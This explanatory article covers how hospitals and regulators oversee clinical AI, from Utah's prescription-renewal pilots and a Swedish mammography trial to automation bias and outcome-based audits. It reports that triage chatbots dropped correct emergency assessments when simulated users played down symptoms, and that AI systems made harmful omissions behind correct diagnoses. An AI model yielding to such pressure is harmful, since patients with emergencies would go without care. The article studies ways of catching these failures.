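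In the state's own description, which differs slightly, two physicians approve each prescription in the first stage, and monthly audits cover at least 10% of prescriptions in the last. To leave the first stage, a pilot needs at least 95% agreement between the AI and the physicians, and no missed "hard stops". These are conditions, such as pregnancy, that should make the AI block the request or call a physician.

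That gate is a weak test of the hard stops, because few patients have one. If 5% of 500 patients do, the AI could recognise all 25 and still miss up to 11% of such patients in the long run. The company could also test the AI on several hundred simulated patients who are pregnant, under 18 or otherwise ineligible.

An older pilot lets an AI from Doctronic renew common medicines that a clinician has already prescribed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists nearly 200 of these medicines. Physicians were to review the first 250 patients' renewals before the pharmacy received them and the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards, then check 5–10% of renewals each month.

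The state later required each group of medicines to reach 250 prescriptions separately. This was sensible because the list includes vitamins and hay fever tablets as well as apixaban, a drug that prevents clots and can cause serious bleeding. Under the original rule, the AI could have qualified for independence on vitamin prescriptions and then handled apixaban prescriptions independently. The state also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms.

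Even if renewing a prescription is a low-risk task, the patient's disease may not be low-risk. Doctronic's renewal list includes albuterol for asthma and nitroglycerin for angina, which is chest pain from narrowed heart arteries. A patient who needs either drug more often than usual may be getting dangerously ill. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects to treating renewals as safe to automate, because the doctor may need to notice a change in the patient's condition, an overdue blood test or a new side effect. Doctronic's system has to ask about symptoms and refer complex cases to a physician, so the pilot's safety depends heavily on whether the system recognises those cases.

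In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The state refused. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce argued that the pilot was already safe because a physician still reviewed every renewal. That was a fair answer about the first stage, but it did not address what would happen when the review became lighter.

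The early results are mildly reassuring. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that after about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic rated its disagreements with clinicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. Slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* add that the AI agreed with clinicians as often as they agreed with each other and tended to be too cautious. But the slides give no figures, and all of this evidence comes from patients whose renewals a physician had checked.

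Two other rules in the agreements would also suit hospitals. If a severe adverse event occurs, the company must tell the state within 24 hours, and physicians go back to reviewing everything. The agreements also aim to ensure that a company gains nothing by referring fewer patients to a physician. Otherwise, a vendor paid for each case its AI closes would have a reason to set the referral threshold too high.

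### How many people read each scan

A Swedish breast cancer screening trial of about 106,000 women used AI to vary the amount of human review within a single disease. In the AI group, a risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan, while two radiologists read every scan without AI in the comparison group. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports that screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, with no increase in false alarms. Interim results showed that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

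Interval cancers, which come to light between screenings and include cancers that the screening missed, were 12% less common in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial is therefore good evidence that one radiologist with AI can safely replace two for many scans. It does not show that AI can replace the remaining radiologist, because a person still read every scan.

Emergency departments can also use AI to advise a nurse who assesses every patient. Taylor and colleagues evaluated such a tool in practice. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence* (Cheng, 2026) reports that nurses who used it identified patients needing critical care more accurately, and that patients moved through the department faster. The evaluation measured the nurse and the AI together, which makes it more useful than a test on vignettes but means it can't show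 how the tool would perform alone.

### When the human check fails

The high column of the table is safe only if the doctor notices the AI's mistakes. If the AI wrongly judges ten heart attacks to be harmless, the number that remain after review is

$$10 \times (1 - c)$$

where $c$ is the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer catches. It is tempting to use the doctor's usual accuracy for $c$. A doctor who recognises 95% of heart attacks would then leave about half a missed case. But this assumes that the doctor judges each patient as if the AI had offered no opinion.

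Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's answer even when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their share still fell from 82% to 46%, so even their review was not a reliable check.

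*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a deployment in which 67 of 115 actively harmful AI recommendations ended up in the final clinical records. If reviewers stopped such errors at the same rate, 42%, about six of the ten heart attacks would remain.

Repetition probably makes the problem worse. A physician who agrees with the AI 95% of the time approves 19 cases for every one that needs a change, and may start to approve them without reading closely. Frequent false alarms have a similar effect, known as alert fatigue, so a very low threshold for the high column could bring more patients into review and make the review less careful.

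A hospital can measure $c$ by adding cases with known AI errors to the review queue, as long as someone removes them before they affect a patient's care. If a team catches 48 of 60 planted errors, its true catch rate is probably between 68% and 88%. The hospital can also have reviewers write down their own judgement before they see the AI's. That takes longer, so it makes most sense for high-tier diseases.

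#### Unsafe steps behind a correct diagnosis

Checking only the final diagnosis would miss many dangerous decisions. Chen and colleagues replayed 300 cases in stages and gave AI systems only the information available at each point. At every stage, the AI had to recommend tests and treatment and say whether to send the patient home. People with clinical training then rated the potential harm of these decisions in a sample of the replays.

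| Source of cases | Correct final diagnoses that followed at least one potentially harmful decision |
|---|---|
| Cardiology patients at a Chinese hospital | 55.2% |
| Cardiology patients at a US hospital | 76.2% |
| Written cases from several specialties | 39.6% |

At the Chinese hospital, GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable final diagnosis in 91.6% of its replays, but 35.2% of those included a potentially harmful decision. The most common failure was leaving out something urgent, such as a first-day dose of a drug to prevent clots. Reviewers can easily miss these omissions because nothing on the screen is wrong.

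The exact percentages are uncertain because no patient received the recommended care, some of the models were small or old, and clinical raters often disagreed about harm. When ten raters judged the same 50 errors in a pilot study, their agreement was only slightly better than chance (kappa 0.16). But the problem appeared in all three sources and every system, so it is unlikely to come from one hospital's records or one weak model.

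At the Chinese hospital, 23% of decisions at admission were potentially harmful, compared with 29% at the last stage before discharge. A hospital that reviews only the AI's first assessment would not check the decision to send a patient home.

Chen and colleagues also tested what happens after a reviewer objects. They ran 150 replays up to the AI's first error and continued each in several ways. The AI fixed 24.8% of the errors when the feedback only told it to reconsider, and 73.6% when the feedback explained the problem and the right action. However, a new, unrelated problem appeared within the next two stages in 30.2% of the replays with an explanation and 19.7% of those without one. The AI sometimes kept following a correction after new test results had made it outdated.

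A "reject" button alone is a poor safeguard if the AI goes on managing the patient. The reviewer should have to give a reason, and a clinician should check the AI's next few decisions. Better still, after a serious error in a high-tier case, the doctor could take over and use the AI only for advice.

### Missed serious cases in the low tier

Closer review of the patients an AI rates as high risk doesn't catch dangerous cases it has rated as low risk. In the invented table near the start, the system flagged 116 of 1,000 patients and missed two with a serious disease among the other 884. Even if doctors reviewed the 116 perfectly, they would miss those two because nobody would review the other 884.

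Patients can also persuade a chatbot to abandon a correct assessment. *SIM-UT* (2026) tested triage chatbots built on ChatGPT, Claude and MedGemma in conversations with simulated users. The chatbots at first recognised emergencies such as bleeding in pregnancy and possible meningitis in a child. When the user played down the symptoms without giving any new medical facts, the chatbots became less cautious and ended the conversation without further action. This is why only a clinician, not the AI, may move a patient down from the high column in the table.

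User ratings are unlikely to reveal these failures, so the hospital has to look for missed cases itself. Someone who hopes that a symptom is harmless will probably be pleased to hear that it is, and may rate the chatbot highly even when the symptom needs emergency care.

Random audits find rare errors slowly. Suppose the AI puts 800 of the 1,000 daily patients in the low tier and one in 2,000 of them has a serious disease that it missed, which makes 12 missed cases in a 30-day month. An audit of 2% would cover 480 patients a month and find one missed case about every four months, even if the auditors never overlooked one. They probably would overlook some if they read only the transcript, because a chatbot that never asked about chest pain can leave a record that looks like simple indigestion, so the auditor should also call the patient.

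Following up outcomes is much more powerful. The hospital can check which of the 24,000 low-column patients died or needed emergency admission within 30 days, then have a doctor examine those cases. Most will be unrelated to the AI's advice. For cancer, the hospital would need to check registries for a year or more, since a missed lung tumour rarely causes an emergency within a month.

Audits are still necessary, because follow-up overlooks people who go to another hospital and people who recover by luck. A hospital can get more from the same number of audits by concentrating on patients just below the threshold. For example, it could audit 10% of those with a $P_H$ between 0.5% and 1%, and 1% of the rest. It then has to weight each missed case by how unlikely it was to be in the sample:

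$$\text{Estimated missed cases} = \sum_j \frac{1}{\pi_j}$$

Here $\pi_j$ is the probability that the hospital audited missed case $j$. Three missed cases near the threshold would count as 30 and one from the rest would count as 100, for an estimate of 130. The weighting prevents the extra audits from distorting the total, but the estimate is very rough because 100 of the 130 comes from one patient. Chen and colleagues used the same kind of weighting to estimate rates for all the replays when people had rated only a sample of them.

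The hospital can also use the follow-up data to decide when to suspend the AI. Utah's rule of stopping after one severe event suits a small acne pilot, but it would keep a triage system with 12 expected missed cases a month suspended almost all the time. If the hospital has accepted that rate, it could suspend the AI when missed cases reach 20 in a month, which would happen by chance in only about 2% of months. If the true rate doubled, the count would have about an 82% chance of reaching 20 in the first month, assuming follow-up found every case.

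Outcomes take at least 30 days to collect, so thousands of patients could use a faulty update before the count rises. The hospital should therefore run every new version on a fixed set of high-tier test cases before any patient uses it. It should also investigate each death immediately and, if the AI would give the same advice again, return all patients with the same complaint to full review.
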